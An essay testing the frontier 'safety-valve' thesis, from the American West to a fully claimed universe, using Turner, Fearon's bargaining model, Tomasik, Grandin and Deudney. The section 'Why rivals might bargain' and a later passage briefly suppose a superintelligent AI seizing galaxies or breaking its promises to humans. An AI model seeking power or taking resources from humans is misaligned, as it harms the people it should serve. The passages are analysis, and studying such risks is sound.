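# Frontier closure and the safety-valve thesis applied to the end of cosmic colonization

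## The frontier, its closing, and what a fully claimed universe means

The safety-valve thesis holds that open land keeps a society calmer by letting discontented people leave instead of fight, so conflict rises when the land runs out. The thesis developed around the settlement of the American West in the nineteenth century and is named after the steam-engine valve that releases pressure before the boiler bursts. Historians have argued over it since at least the 1930s. It might also apply to the end of cosmic colonization. If people or their machines ever settle other galaxies, they will at some point run out of unclaimed ones, and whoever is alive then, perhaps humans alongside far more capable AIs, will have to share what exists, with no unclaimed territory left to move to. Few writers have asked directly whether that would lead to war or a lasting agreement.

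### The frontier line and free land

A frontier, in the American sense, is the edge of settlement, beyond which newcomers can still take land. Census officials defined it by population density. Porter, Gannett and Hunt, in *Progress of the Nation*, their account of the 1890 census, worked mostly county by county. They excluded every town of 8,000 people or more, spread the remaining population evenly over the county, and drew the frontier line where density fell to two persons per square mile. Beyond it they expected only a few ranchers, trappers and fishermen, with some mining parties and lumber camps. Their thinnest class of settled country, just inside the line, had at least two and fewer than six persons per square mile and could live off grazing alone.

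Later writers disagree about which side of the line to call the frontier. The Census Bureau's *Following the Frontier Line, 1790 to 1890* (2012) applies the term to land with fewer than two people per square mile. The economists Samuel Bazzi, Martin Fiszbein and Mesay Gebresilasse, whose work is described in Boston University's *The American Frontier Shapes Us Today, BU Researchers Say*, apply it to counties within 100 kilometres of the line that had fewer than six people per square mile. The choice makes little difference. The historian Frederick Jackson Turner, in *The Significance of the Frontier in American History*, the 1893 essay that made the subject famous, called the term elastic and was content to leave it that way.

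In 1880 the American frontier line ran for 3,337 miles. Ten years later Porter and colleagues could no longer draw it. They wrote that isolated settlements had so broken up the unsettled area that "there can hardly be said to be a frontier line", and they dropped the subject from future census reports. Turner opened his essay with this announcement and took it as the end of an era.

When the continuous frontier line ended in 1890, about a third of the country outside Alaska still had fewer than two people per square mile. The settled area was 1,947,280 square miles, out of a land surface of 2,970,000. Settlers had added 377,715 square miles of that in the previous decade, more than in any decade before. People could also still move on. When the rains failed on the western plains in the late 1880s, thousands of families left for Oklahoma and the Rocky Mountains, and Kansas lost some 90,000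 people between 1888 and 1890. Even in 1980, according to *Survival of the American Frontier* in Resources, 143 western counties had fewer than two people per square mile. The year 1890 therefore marks the end of a continuous frontier line but not the end of available land, which matters for anyone testing the safety-valve thesis by comparing the years before and after.

Native Americans already lived on this land, which settlers called free because they could take it cheaply. The frontier maps leave out "Indians not taxed", the census term for those living under tribal government, though officials separately counted 325,464 people in the Indian Territory and on reservations in 1890. Turner celebrated the westward movement but wrote that each frontier "was won by a series of Indian wars".

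The best-known route to a farm was the Homestead Act, which Abraham Lincoln signed on 20 May 1862. A settler could claim up to 160 acres of public land for $18 in fees, and received full title after living there for five years, building a house, and farming and improving the land. After six months' residence, a settler could instead buy the claim outright for $1.25 an acre, or $200 for the full 160 acres. Lincoln had spoken the year before in favour of sharing out the "wild lands" so that every man could better his condition. Some employers opposed the giveaway because they expected to lose workers or have to pay them more, which suggests that some of the people who stood to lose from a safety valve believed in it. The fees were small, but a family also needed transport, tools, animals and enough food to last until a harvest, which the Act did not provide.

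The thesis claims both that open land kept conflict at home lower than it would otherwise have been and that conflict rises once the land is gone. People tend to conflate these claims, but evidence for the first does not establish the second, because cities, emigration or rising wages could have relieved discontent after the land ran out. Closure might also bring conflict even if the frontier had never relieved much discontent, because expanding groups had run into each other. Both claims concern conflict at home, but people who leave a quarrel in Boston and take land in Dakota have reduced one conflict and possibly begun another, so a fair accounting would have to include both conflicts.

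### Why space runs out too

Even if space is infinite, anyone can reach only a finite part of it. Nothing travels faster than light, and the universe is expanding at a growing rate, so a probe leaving today could never catch sufficiently distant galaxies, even at close to the speed of light. The galaxies it could still reach make up the reachable universe. There are finitely many of them, each holds a finite amount of matter and energy, and the number shrinks the longer departure is delayed. A fully claimed universe is one in which every reachable resource has an owner, by occupation or by agreement. As far as anyone knows, these galaxies are uninhabited, so "free land" would describe them more accurately than it described Dakota, where Native peoples already lived.

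"Closure" could mean three different events, and they may lie enormously far apart in time.

An agreement alone could close the frontier on paper, giving the universe owners while nearly all of it is still empty. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay on why groups with different values should strike deals, Tomasik (2013) argues that the easiest time to divide the future among rival factions is before the first self-replicating probes set out. Each faction could take its own region, or all of them could agree on a single mixture of aims and send it everywhere. The second arrangement would leave no faction with a reason to grab more than its fair share. Distant owners might not keep to either deal, however, and Tomasik doubts that one galaxy could inspect another.

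The Louisiana Purchase is a partial parallel. When the United States bought the territory in 1803, it was entirely unsettled by the census officials' standards. The purchase closed the land to rival states and opened it to American farmers. A legal claim can therefore close a frontier to governments while leaving it open to individuals, which raises the question of whom any given closure excludes.

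Closure by occupation comes much later, when somebody is physically present in every reachable galaxy.

A frontier can also effectively close while new territory is still arriving, if it arrives too slowly to matter. Suppose a civilization spreads in every direction at a constant speed through evenly scattered resources. After *t* years its volume is proportional to *t*³, so its territory grows by a fraction of about 3/*t* each year, whatever the speed. The yearly gain is 10 per cent after 30 years, 1 per cent after 300 and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A population or economy that keeps growing at 1 per cent a year would therefore grow faster than its territory after three centuries, with almost the whole reachable universe still unclaimed. Real galaxies are clumped, and cosmic expansion slows the later stages further, but the general pattern should still hold. A person living well behind a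 front that moves at nearly the speed of light can never overtake it, so the frontier is already closed to them even if unclaimed territory remains beyond it.

### Why rivals might bargain

A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than humans at virtually every task, need not want what humans want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) lists AI takeover and the allocation of newly valuable resources in space as separate challenges that rapid AI progress would bring. Considered together, they raise the question of why a powerful AI would negotiate over the galaxies when it could try to take them.

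One answer comes from the political scientist James Fearon. His *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight when fighting is expensive. Imagine two parties dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps its share. If they don't, either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is then worth an average of $30 to each party (half of $100, minus $20). Neither should accept less than that, but any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. Bargaining theorists call the $30 a disagreement payoff, meaning what a party gets if the two don't reach a bargain.

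In general, suppose the whole prize is worth 1, side A wins a war with probability *p*, and fighting causes losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, measured on the same scale. A gets *p* − *a* from war on average, and B gets 1 − *p* − *b*. Both sides therefore prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this range is *a* + *b*, so there is room for a deal as long as fighting causes some loss.

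Even if both sides prefer a bargain to war, it may be a bad one for humans. Suppose, to use arbitrary numbers, that humans had a 2 per cent chance of beating an AI and that war would cost each side 5 per cent of the prize. Humans would do better to accept nothing than to fight, while the AI would give up as much as 7 per cent to avoid war. A bargain is therefore possible, but it would give humans somewhere between nothing and 7 per cent.

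Fearon calls war the "outside option" in this example. For questions about frontiers, the term is better reserved for what a party can get by leaving the bargain and going elsewhere, because closure removes the option to leave but not the option to fight. Fearon does not consider this kind of exit, but his example can easily be extended to include it. If one player can leave for free land worth $40, she will refuse any share below $40, but she will never fight, because leaving is worth more than the average of $30 she would get from war. If the land is no longer available, she becomes easier to satisfy, because she will accept anything above $30. But offering her less than that, say $25, becomes more dangerous, because she no longer has a peaceful way to refuse. Much of the disagreement over frontier closure is about which of these effects is larger in practice.

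In a fully claimed universe, one party can gain galaxies only if another loses them. The dispute as a whole is not zero-sum, however, because war destroys value ($40 in Fearon's example) and avoiding it leaves more to share. What the parties care about need not be zero-sum either. Tomasik imagines two evenly matched factions racing to control the first human-level AI: ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals. Total victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat nothing, so an even race is worth 50 to each. But if the welfarists remove the animals that the ecologists care least about and keep some of everything else, each side might get 60 for certain. These factions are human, so replacing one of them with an AI is an extrapolation, but it seems reasonable if the AI's goals differ from ours without being their exact opposite.

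Fearon's result depends on assumptions, some of which fit a contest over galaxies better than others. The prize must be divisible, and a large stock of galaxies is. The parties must also not prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average outcome. Fearon thinks few leaders have had that preference, with Hitler as a possible exception, but an AI might. Tomasik describes an agent for whom the value of a brain grows with the square of its size. An even chance at all the matter, *M*, is worth *M*²/2 to this agent, while half the matter for certain is worth only *M*²/4, so it would rather fight for everything if the war's losses were small enough. Tomasik expects agents like this to be rare.

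Two parties may miss a deal that would be better for both, because each knows things about its own strength that the other does not and has reason to bluff about them. If both are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. The other main obstacle in Fearon's account is the commitment problem, in which a party that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's terms later. A state that sees its rival rising may therefore attack early, even though both would prefer a deal that held. Humans bargaining with an AI that improves faster than they do would have the same reason to doubt its promises.

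## The view that open land drained conflict and its end brings conflict back

The idea that a society can relieve discontent by sending people abroad is older than the settlement of the American plains. In *Philosophy of Right* (1820), Hegel traced the pressure for colonies to the way a commercial society makes some of its members poor. Industry divides work into narrow tasks, and people who know only one task suffer when demand falls. In his view, the poor become a dangerous "rabble" only when they also resent the rich and the government and feel that society has wronged them.

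Hegel thought the obvious remedies for poverty would fail. If the rich or public charities support the poor, the poor lose the self-respect that comes from earning a living. If the authorities give them work instead, they add to the surplus of unsold goods that caused the problem. So a society can have an excess of wealth and still not be rich enough to prevent poverty. It looks abroad for markets and then for colonies, where some of its people can return to family farming and buy what its factories make.

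These passages do not cover what happens when there is nowhere left to colonize. Hegel came closer in his lectures on the philosophy of history, where he said that the French Revolution would not have occurred if the forests of Germany had still existed. He also expected North America to become comparable with Europe only once its open space had filled and its people were crowded together. These remarks already contain most of the safety-valve thesis, though he offered little evidence for it.

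Edward Gibbon Wakefield, an English promoter of colonies, turned the idea into a policy. In books published between 1829 and 1849, he argued that Britain had too much capital and too many workers for its land, which kept both profits and wages low, and that emigration would raise both. But he saw that where colonial land was almost free, labourers soon left their employers to farm for themselves. His favourite example was Thomas Peel, who took labourers and a large stock of supplies to the Swan River in Western Australia and was soon left without a servant. Wakefield proposed selling colonial land at a "sufficient price", high enough that a labourer would have to work for wages for some years before he could buy any. The proceeds would pay for more labourers to emigrate.

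The American land reformers of the 1840s wanted the opposite. George Henry Evans, an English-born printer in New York, helped found the National Reform Association in 1844, and its supporters campaigned under the slogan "Vote Yourself a Farm". They wanted the government to give public land to settlers in limited amounts and keep it away from speculators. Workers who went west would stop competing for city jobs, and those who stayed could hold out for better pay.

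Evans and Wakefield agreed that free land strengthens workers against employers, although Evans wanted this and Wakefield wanted to limit it. Their agreement is some evidence for the claim, but Peel's labourers had free land beside them, while a worker in New York had to cross half a continent to reach it.

### Turner's gate of escape

Turner's *The Frontier in American History* (1920) collects the essays in which he developed his own version of the safety-valve thesis. People often cite the 1893 essay for the thesis, but it contains little of it. Turner was mainly interested in national character, and the "gate of escape" he described there led away from "the bondage of the past", meaning inherited customs and ideas. He came closest to an argument about class when he claimed that free land gave people the chance of a decent living, and that this economic power secured political power.

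He wrote more directly about closure in 1896, in "The Problem of the West". He argued that farmers who failed in one place could no longer start again on a new frontier, and that their energy was "turning into channels of agitation". He was thinking of the indebted farmers of the plains and their campaign against the gold standard. He also thought the old push westward was behind growing demands for sea power, a canal between the oceans and influence over neighbouring countries.

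Turner made the full argument in 1903, in *Contributions of the West to American Democracy*. Whenever eastern employers pressed on their workers, or governments restricted ordinary people, "there was this gate of escape to the free conditions of the frontier". He wrote that nobody would accept low wages and permanent inferiority when free land was available. In *The Colonization of the West, 1820-1830*, Turner (1906) reported that wild land in the West sold for about two dollars an acre, and that squatters could occupy it with little interference. Farms not much further east cost between twenty and fifty dollars an acre.

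Turner observed in 1903 that within about ten years the free land had run out. At the same time, a few corporations had gained control of iron, coal and much of the railway system, the United States had acquired territory overseas, and the political parties had begun to divide over socialism. Turner knew that the government still owned vast tracts, but most of this land was mountain or desert. Settlers would need capital and cooperation to use even a small part of it, so the frontier had closed to poor families with only an axe and a plough.

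Turner worried that wealth would become so concentrated that American democracy would be "an appearance rather than a reality". He did not predict civil war, and he hoped that legislation, public schools and pioneer ideals could do some of what free land had done. He also did not show that closure had caused the other changes on his list. Railways and modern finance would probably have produced giant corporations even if homesteads had remained plentiful.

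### Fear of closure

Many people had reached similar conclusions before Turner. The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay told an American correspondent in 1857 that free land was only postponing the republic's troubles. He expected hungry voters to plunder the rich once the land was gone, and the country to fall to a dictator or into barbarism in the twentieth century, though it did neither.

Wrobel (1991), in *The Closing Gates of Democracy*, found the same anxiety spreading among American writers from the 1870s, before the 1890 census. In 1871 the reformer Henry George estimated that 450 million acres of unsettled public land could be farmed, while the population was growing by 24 per cent a decade. He concluded that within a generation Americans would be astonished at how recklessly they had given the land away. In the late 1880s the British writer James Bryce called the West a "safety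 valve" and expected wages to fall, work to become scarcer and pauperism to increase when it filled. The Italian economist Achille Loria thought the full occupation of the soil was already destroying American democracy.

Fear that the frontier was closing affected policy and public debate. In 1887 Congress restricted foreign ownership of land. The Dawes Act of the same year opened millions of acres of Indian reservations to white settlement, and Wrobel counts both land hunger and humanitarian concerns among the motives for the act. When officials opened more Indian land in what is now Oklahoma on 22 April 1889, thousands of homesteaders raced in. Opponents of immigration argued that the country no longer had farms to offer newcomers. A few writers wanted to annex Canada, and in 1890 the Canadian businessman Erastus Wiman asked whether the time had come to capture it. Most Americans were indifferent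 to annexation, and Wrobel doubts that closure had much influence on foreign policy in the 1880s.

All this is good evidence that people believed the thesis, but weaker evidence that it was true. Thomas Donaldson, a member of the federal Public Land Commission, announced in 1884 that only five million acres of purely agricultural land remained in public hands in the West. He was badly wrong. Settlers took up more land under the Homestead Act in the first two decades of the twentieth century than in all of the nineteenth, partly because new dry-farming methods made more of it usable. The 1880s were also among the most prosperous years of the century. That people grew anxious anyway suggests they were reacting to what they expected as much as to any shortage they had felt.

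### Four ways open land might keep the peace

The safety-valve thesis combines at least four claims about why open land calms people, and they have different implications for closure.

The simplest explanation of how open land drains conflict is that discontented people leave. If so, conflict should build gradually after the frontier closes, as each year's discontented people stay where they are, and it should build fastest in the places that used to send the most people away. Emigration to another country could postpone the effect, since any destination would work as well as a frontier.

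Open land could reduce conflict even if the people who left were not the ones who would have rioted. Billington (1958), in *How the Frontier Shaped the American Character*, defended much of Turner's work but accepted that few factory workers could afford to go west. He argued that until the Civil War the frontier drew away struggling eastern farmers, thousands of whom would otherwise have looked for factory jobs. On his account, closure would affect the factories indirectly, as rural families with nowhere else to farm moved to town.

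The chance to leave might also raise wages, even if nobody leaves. Suppose a worker could make $300 a year on a western farm, but moving and equipment would cost him the equivalent of $60 a year. His employer has to pay him at least $240 to keep him. If the land runs out and his next best option is a $180 job in another town, his employer can cut his pay by up to $60. Economists have since tested how much western land affected eastern wages.

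Even if the effect was large, closure need not lead to conflict, because workers who can no longer leave for farms of their own will settle for less. Wakefield wanted land to be expensive because he expected labourers who could not buy farms to keep working for wages, and he would hardly have recommended this if he had expected them to revolt. The wage argument therefore gives more reason to expect closure to hurt the weaker party than to expect that party to fight.

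A third possibility is that new land makes it easier to satisfy everyone. Suppose a country has an income of 100, with 60 going to the rich and 40 to the poor. If new land adds 2, the poor can have 42 without taking anything from the rich. If nothing is added, the poor can gain only at the expense of the rich, and politics becomes a struggle over shares. American settlers gained a great deal of land. Turner calculated that the nation's farms grew by an area the size of France in the 1870s, and by an area equal to France, Germany, England and Wales combined between 1880 and 1900.

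If open land drained conflict, closing the frontier should make politics more bitter, but only if nothing else is growing. Better machines can raise incomes as well as new land can, and American industry went on expanding long after 1890. Defenders of the argument can therefore always explain a lack of conflict by pointing to some other source of growth. The best test would be a society that ran out of land and technical progress at about the same time.

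Finally, the hope of land might make inequality easier to bear. The journalist Charles Nordhoff, one of the writers Wrobel discusses, guessed in 1875 that one poor labourer in a thousand took up public land. But he thought the others were more contented because they knew they could, which made their position feel like a choice. George made the same argument about city dwellers who had never thought of going west. If Nordhoff and George were right, the thesis can hold even if few workers moved.

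Hope depends on what people believe, so it could fail decades before the land runs out or last for decades afterwards. The change might also be abrupt. In 1973 the economist Albert Hirschman compared tolerance of inequality to the mood of drivers stuck in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, the drivers who are still stuck feel better because they expect to move soon. If they never do, they become furious. Closure could have the same effect on people who had put up with low wages because they expected to own a farm. This version is very hard to test, because contentment leaves few records and almost any quiet period could be attributed to hope.

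### From the Great Frontier to Mars

The Texas historian Walter Prescott Webb applied the idea to the whole of Western civilization. In *The Great Frontier* (1952), he treated western Europe in 1500 as a single metropolis, with about 100 million people on 3.75 million square miles. The Americas, Australia and the other territories that Europeans seized added around 20 million square miles, which cut the density from about 27 people per square mile to fewer than five. Webb believed that this windfall produced a boom lasting some four centuries, and that modern capitalism and democracy developed during it. Population growth had used up the extra space by about 1930, and he doubted that institutions formed during the boom would suit a world without a frontier.

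Webb's argument relied mostly on growth. Halford Mackinder and Lenin had already written about rivalry between states in a fully occupied world, but Webb was more concerned with what would happen to free institutions when the windfall ended. He also doubted that science could serve as a new frontier. That doubt looks weak in hindsight, because incomes in Western countries rose faster in the two decades after his book appeared than they had while the frontier was open, even though hardly any new land became available.

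In *The High Frontier* (1976), the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed to reopen the frontier by building large rotating habitats in space from lunar and asteroid material. He estimated that the asteroids alone could provide about 3,000 times the land area of the Earth. He hoped that this much room, where nobody already lived, would relieve pressure on the Earth and weaken the motive for wars over territory. But a population that grows by 2 per cent a year, close to the world's rate at the time, grows 3,000-fold in about 400 years. At that rate, O'Neill's habitats would postpone closure by roughly as long as Webb's frontier had.

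Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer, borrowed Turner's argument and echoed his title in *The Significance of the Martian Frontier* (1994). He blamed the loss of the frontier for a stagnant society with a rigid power structure and less invention. He thought Mars could reverse this because labour would be scarce there, which would make each worker valuable and give people a strong reason to invent machines. This adds technical progress to the wage argument. He preferred Mars to Antarctica or the sea floor because it was far enough away for settlers to escape existing governments.

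Zubrin went further than Turner on conflict, arguing that people who believe resources are fixed will come to regard every other nation as an enemy, which eventually leads to tyranny and war. "Only in a universe of unlimited resources can all men be brothers," he wrote. His claim is probably too strong, since plenty of neighbours with fixed borders live in peace, but it is the clearest statement of what the thesis would mean if it held everywhere and for ever.

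### What the thesis implies for a fully claimed universe

O'Neill and Zubrin argued for opening a frontier, and neither based his case on what would happen once every reachable galaxy had an owner, so any answer drawn from their work is an inference. Zubrin claimed that brotherhood requires unlimited resources, but the reachable universe is finite. If he was right, peace could last only while people expected the limit to stay far away.

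The argument from growth probably applies best to cosmic colonization. Industry could replace land as a source of growth after 1890 because there was still a great deal to invent. A civilization that had occupied every reachable galaxy would be extremely old and might have discovered nearly all the technology worth having. In that case, neither new territory nor better methods would add much to total wealth. Groups with different values could still trade, but growth would no longer offer an easy way to satisfy them all.

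While unclaimed galaxies remain, groups that cannot live together can settle far apart. Once every galaxy has an owner, a new dissident group can go only where an owner will accept it. But closure would not bring back the groups that had already left, and many of them would still be millions of light years apart. The thesis therefore suggests that closure would cause more conflict within each territory than between distant ones.

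Losing the chance to leave might harm humans less than it harmed Turner's workers, because humans who could not outrun a superintelligent AI's probes had little chance to begin with. The AI's ability to expand elsewhere could matter more to them. An AI that wants more resources can take unclaimed galaxies while any remain, but after that everything it might want belongs to someone. The nearest American parallel is the Dawes Act, which Congress passed when many settlers feared that the free land was nearly gone, though the parallel is imperfect because settlers had been taking Native land for more than two centuries while the frontier was wide open.

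If expectations matter as much as Nordhoff and George thought, conflict could also break out long before closure. Americans in the 1880s misjudged how much land was left, but a civilization with good astronomy could estimate the limit of its expansion almost from the start. Each party would then have a reason to claim territory before its rivals did, and the worst of the conflict might come while most of the universe was still empty.

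## The view that the frontier drained little conflict and caused its own

American workers and employers fought violently while the West was still open. In July 1877, after repeated wage cuts, railway workers stopped trains from West Virginia to Missouri, and about 100 people died as militia and federal troops put down the strikes. In May 1886 hundreds of thousands of workers struck for an eight-hour day, and someone threw a bomb at police near Haymarket Square in Chicago, which set off a national panic about anarchists. Critics of the safety-valve thesis ask why free land did so little to prevent this. Some add that taking the land caused more bloodshed than it could have prevented.

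### Strikes on an open frontier

Paul Gates, a historian of public land, compiled yearly counts of homestead claims in his *History of Public Land Law Development* (1968). Settlers filed about 18,000 claims in 1877, the fewest in ten years, and about 62,000 in 1886, the most in any year of the nineteenth century. Serious unrest therefore occurred both when few settlers were claiming free land and when a record number were.

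Claims also tended to fall when business was bad and rise when it improved. They dropped by more than half between 1871 and 1877, during a long depression. If the frontier had worked as a safety valve, claims should have risen in hard times. They probably fell because people who had lost their jobs could not pay for the move, as labour critics such as Fred Shannon and Clarence Danhof later argued. The year after the railway strikes, 1878, was an exception, when claims almost doubled although immigration was very low. A defender of the thesis might guess that some defeated strikers had gone west, but Gates's totals don't show who filed the claims.

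Defenders can also reply that the thesis is only that there would have been more industrial conflict without the land, and that the 1877 strikes might have been worse. That is a fair reply, but accepting it means giving up Turner's stronger claim that nobody would accept low wages while free land was available. The railway workers had accepted low wages for years, and when they finally refused, they went on strike instead of leaving.

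The years after 1890 are also hard to reconcile with the thesis. In Fisher and Birzer's *Was Frederick Jackson Turner's Frontier Thesis Myth or Reality?*, a debate written for students, Andrew Fisher puts the critics' case. Settlers filed 1.4 million homestead claims from 1862 to 1900 and about another million from 1901 to 1913. The annual rate therefore doubled, from roughly 37,000 to 77,000, after the frontier had supposedly closed. Yet the country still had bitter labour disputes, which Fisher blames on the rise of large corporations. Some of the most radical unions, including the Western Federation of Miners, organized in the West, where land should have been easiest to reach.

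Turner thought that most of the remaining land was mountain or desert, and there is much truth in this. In 1906 federal agricultural officials warned that a run of wet years on the high plains would not last, and that settlers who knew only how to farm in wetter country were heading for disaster. Three years later Congress doubled the size of a homestead to 320 acres on land that nobody could irrigate. Settlers filed about 99,000 claims in both 1902 and 1910, but they took 31 per cent more land in 1910. Gates, in *History of Public Land Law Development*, calls their success on these dry farms "spotty". Many claimants never became owners. By 1912, according to Bunk's *Land Acquisition and Dispossession*, the government had received more than 2.3 million claims but granted only 900,000 titles, partly because recent claimants had not yet lived on their land long enough.

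The number of homestead claims also understates how much land was available earlier. During the 1860s people created about 330,000 farms in nine midwestern states but filed fewer than 98,000 claims there. Most of the other farmers bought land from railways, states or speculators, often because it was closer to transport and markets. Some of the later rush for homesteads may therefore reflect a shortage of better land to buy.

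This reply preserves the idea that good land was running out, but it makes 1890 a poor date for closure. The frontier seems to have closed over several decades, with each wave of settlers getting worse land than the last. To attribute the strikes and radical politics of the 1890s to closure, Turner would then have to show that the decline in land quality had already begun to cause hardship.

The 1920s are probably the best candidate for the end of homesteading. Claims fell from about 48,500 in 1920 to 10,500 in 1927. A simple version of the thesis predicts more strikes as the frontier closed, but strikes became much rarer over the same years. Most of the decade was also prosperous, and Congress had sharply restricted immigration, so the decline in strikes is weak evidence that closure had no effect and better evidence that any effect was small enough for other changes to hide.

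### Conflict moved onto other people

In the 1980s the New Western Historians began to give much more attention to the people whom settlers had displaced. According to Nugent's *Does Turner Still Live?* (2020), Patricia Limerick's *The Legacy of Conquest* (1987) became the movement's founding text. Limerick wanted historians to study the West as a place, or many places, whose inhabitants thought of their homelands as the centre of the world. She joked that Turner's frontier was where "white people got scared because they were scarce." She mainly criticized Turner's way of telling the story, but her work also suggests an objection to the safety-valve thesis, namely that settlers may have moved violence west without reducing the total.

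In the volume on Native Americans in the U.S. Census Bureau's *1890 Census*, federal officials estimated, in a passage transcribed by AccessGenealogy, that the United States had fought more than 40 Indian wars since its government began. They put the deaths at about 19,000 white people and 30,000 Native Americans, and thought it safe to add 50 per cent to the Native figure because Native fighters carried away their dead. Between 1866 and 1891 alone, when the Homestead Act was supposed to be reducing conflict, regular troops fought 1,065 engagements, or about one every nine days.

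The estimates leave out deaths from hunger, disease and forced removal, which were probably far more numerous. The officials who made the estimates were also biased, and often wrote about Native fighters with open contempt.

Slate's *Interactive Time-Lapse Map* (2014), by the historian Claudio Saunt, shows that Native Americans lost more than 1.5 billion acres between 1776 and 1887. That is about four-fifths of the land area of the United States outside Alaska. In 1877, the government cut Sioux lands from 134 million acres to 15 million.

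Allen and Leonard (2024), in *Late Homesteading*, link these losses to the rush for land after 1890. They classified the government's acquisitions of Native land in 16 western states as "ceded" if the tribe had received something in exchange and there was no sign of duress or opposition. They classified land as "taken" if, for example, the government had acted alone or had never ratified the treaty. They matched each tract to the settlers who later claimed it. Of nearly 1.3 million homesteads, 63 per cent dated from after 1895. After allowing for soil, terrain and distance from railways, a homestead on taken land was about 31 per cent more likely to date from after 1895 than one on ceded land.

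Allen and Leonard think that the government wanted settlers on this land because its title to the land was doubtful. If a tribe later won in court, a judge could order compensation but would be unlikely to evict thousands of families. Their statistics can't show what officials intended, but they complicate the critics' argument about timing. Much of the land still open after 1890 was available because the government had recently taken it from tribes, and it continued to take land through the allotment of reservations after 1887.

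The frontier also offered little to other groups. By 1848 Mexico had lost about half its territory to the United States, counting Texas. The peace treaty promised citizenship to Mexicans who stayed, but many of them gradually lost their land. Chinese immigrants could not claim homesteads because federal law barred them from becoming citizens.

By 1890, the Sioux had no land left to retreat to. That November, a government agent in South Dakota reported that people on short rations were saying they "had better die fighting" than slowly starve. The following month, soldiers killed at least 128 Sioux at Wounded Knee, and later estimates are roughly twice as high. The army did most of the killing, so this was not a Sioux revolt, but it shows the danger of having no exit better than anything that happened to settlers that year.

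The frontier also divided the settlers. During the 1850s, supporters and opponents of slavery fought over whether Kansas would become a slave state. Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to keep slavery out of the western territories, and southern states began to secede before he took office. The war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. Slavery would probably have divided the country even without new land, but each addition of territory made the existing compromise harder to keep, because Congress had to reopen the question and the two sides had to agree on how to divide the land.

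Even if all this is true, free land could still have made Boston or Chicago calmer, since the thesis concerns only conflict at home. It is harder to argue that free land reduced violence overall. By the officials' figures, the Indian wars killed around 50,000 people, and to make up for those deaths, free land would have had to prevent some 500 outbreaks as deadly as the strikes of 1877. It could have done so only by preventing something like a revolution, and there is little sign that one was close.

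The displacement argument also leads to a different prediction, that closure can bring peace. Once settlers had taken nearly all the land they wanted, they had much less reason to fight for it, and the Indian wars largely ended. That peace came only because the settlers had won, and Native nations went on losing land after the fighting stopped.

### Problems put off

The historian Greg Grandin thinks the safety valve did harm because it worked. He uses the term "safety valve" himself, according to a review in the Los Angeles Times (2019). In *The End of the Myth*, Grandin (2019) argues that Americans avoided dealing with racism, inequality and violence at home by "constant fleeing forward". He credits the point to Martin Luther King, who argued during the Vietnam War that fighting abroad was deepening divisions at home while directing some of their worst consequences outward.

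High Country News describes two of Grandin's main cases. In the 1830s President Andrew Jackson eased resentment between rich and poor whites by driving Native Americans off their land and opening it to settlers. In 1898 the war with Spain helped white northerners and southerners put aside the divisions left by the Civil War by uniting them behind the conquest of other peoples. In both cases expansion reduced a conflict among white Americans while harming other people.

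Grandin's argument is closest to the view that expansion postpones grievances, which is very different from denying that the valve worked. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a society produces ten units of grievance a year and expansion removes eight. If those eight disappear for good, closure raises the annual pressure from two units to ten, which is bad but starts from a low level. If expansion only postpones them, the society has built up 400 units after fifty years and has to face them on top of the new ones. If expansion never removed any grievances, closure changes nothing. Grandin is therefore in some ways more pessimistic about closure than Turner.

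Grandin also dates the frontier's closure much later than Turner did. He argues that Americans kept the frontier going after 1890 through overseas wars, foreign markets and the promise of endless economic growth. According to Macmillan's summary of *The End of the Myth*, the 2008 financial crisis and the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan finally ended it. Grandin sees Donald Trump's election in 2016 and his plan for a border wall as the result of anger that had no outlet left and turned inward.

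If a frontier can be land, trade or war, the safety-valve thesis is hard to test, because anyone can date the frontier's closure to whenever trouble broke out. Nationalist movements also grew after 2008 in countries such as Hungary and France, which had no western frontier to lose. The Civil War, the worst conflict in American history, came in the 1860s, when the country had just expanded to the Pacific. Grandin acknowledges that the war nearly tore the country apart, but its timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that expansion was holding the country together.

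Grandin's argument is more convincing as a warning about habits. People who have always been able to leave may never learn to share a place with those they disagree with. He doesn't think closure has to end badly, because a society that recognizes its limits could choose to share its wealth more fairly, though it could also let some groups dominate others. Extending the warning to other galaxies is an inference, but a civilization that had dealt with every serious disagreement by splitting up might reach the end of its expansion with little experience of compromise.

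### Rivals in space

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that settling space would make humanity less likely to survive. Roy (2020), an engineer who reviewed the book critically, summarizes several of Deudney's reasons. A civilization that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it. Small settlements with fragile life-support systems may need to control their inhabitants so closely that they become tyrannies. Isolated groups could eventually become separate species, and they might fight each other or the Earth with weapons much more powerful than today's.

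The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, made a similar argument in 2018, drawing on Deudney's book before it came out. Torres argued in Nautilus that people living on different worlds would diverge through natural selection and, much faster, through deliberate changes to their bodies and minds. They would also develop their own languages, religions and governments. In time they might be unable to understand each other's intentions, and some might doubt whether others were conscious.

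Groups like these could fall into what political scientists call a security dilemma. One group builds weapons to protect itself, its neighbour sees them as preparation for an attack and builds its own, and the first group then feels less safe. This can happen even if both sides want peace.

People on Earth often escape the problem by setting up a government with the power to punish whoever attacks first. Torres doubts this could work in space. The star Gliese 581 is fairly close, about 20 light years away. If a colony there called for help, the message would take 20 years to arrive, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 80 years to reach the colony. Police would therefore arrive a century after the call, too late to be much use.

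Threatening to retaliate might not deter attacks either, because with a huge number of possible attackers, a victim might never find out whom to punish. A group that expected to be attacked one day would then have a reason to strike first.

On this account, an open frontier causes conflict because every new settlement may become a rival. The account also suggests that closure would not be the decisive moment, since dangerous neighbours would exist long before anyone reached the last unclaimed galaxy, and running out of territory would not make them trust each other more.

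The American West is only a partial test of this argument. Settlers usually remained under the same federal government as the people they had left behind, so both groups were subject to its courts and army. The Indian wars are a closer parallel, because each side doubted the other's promises and no higher authority could enforce them.

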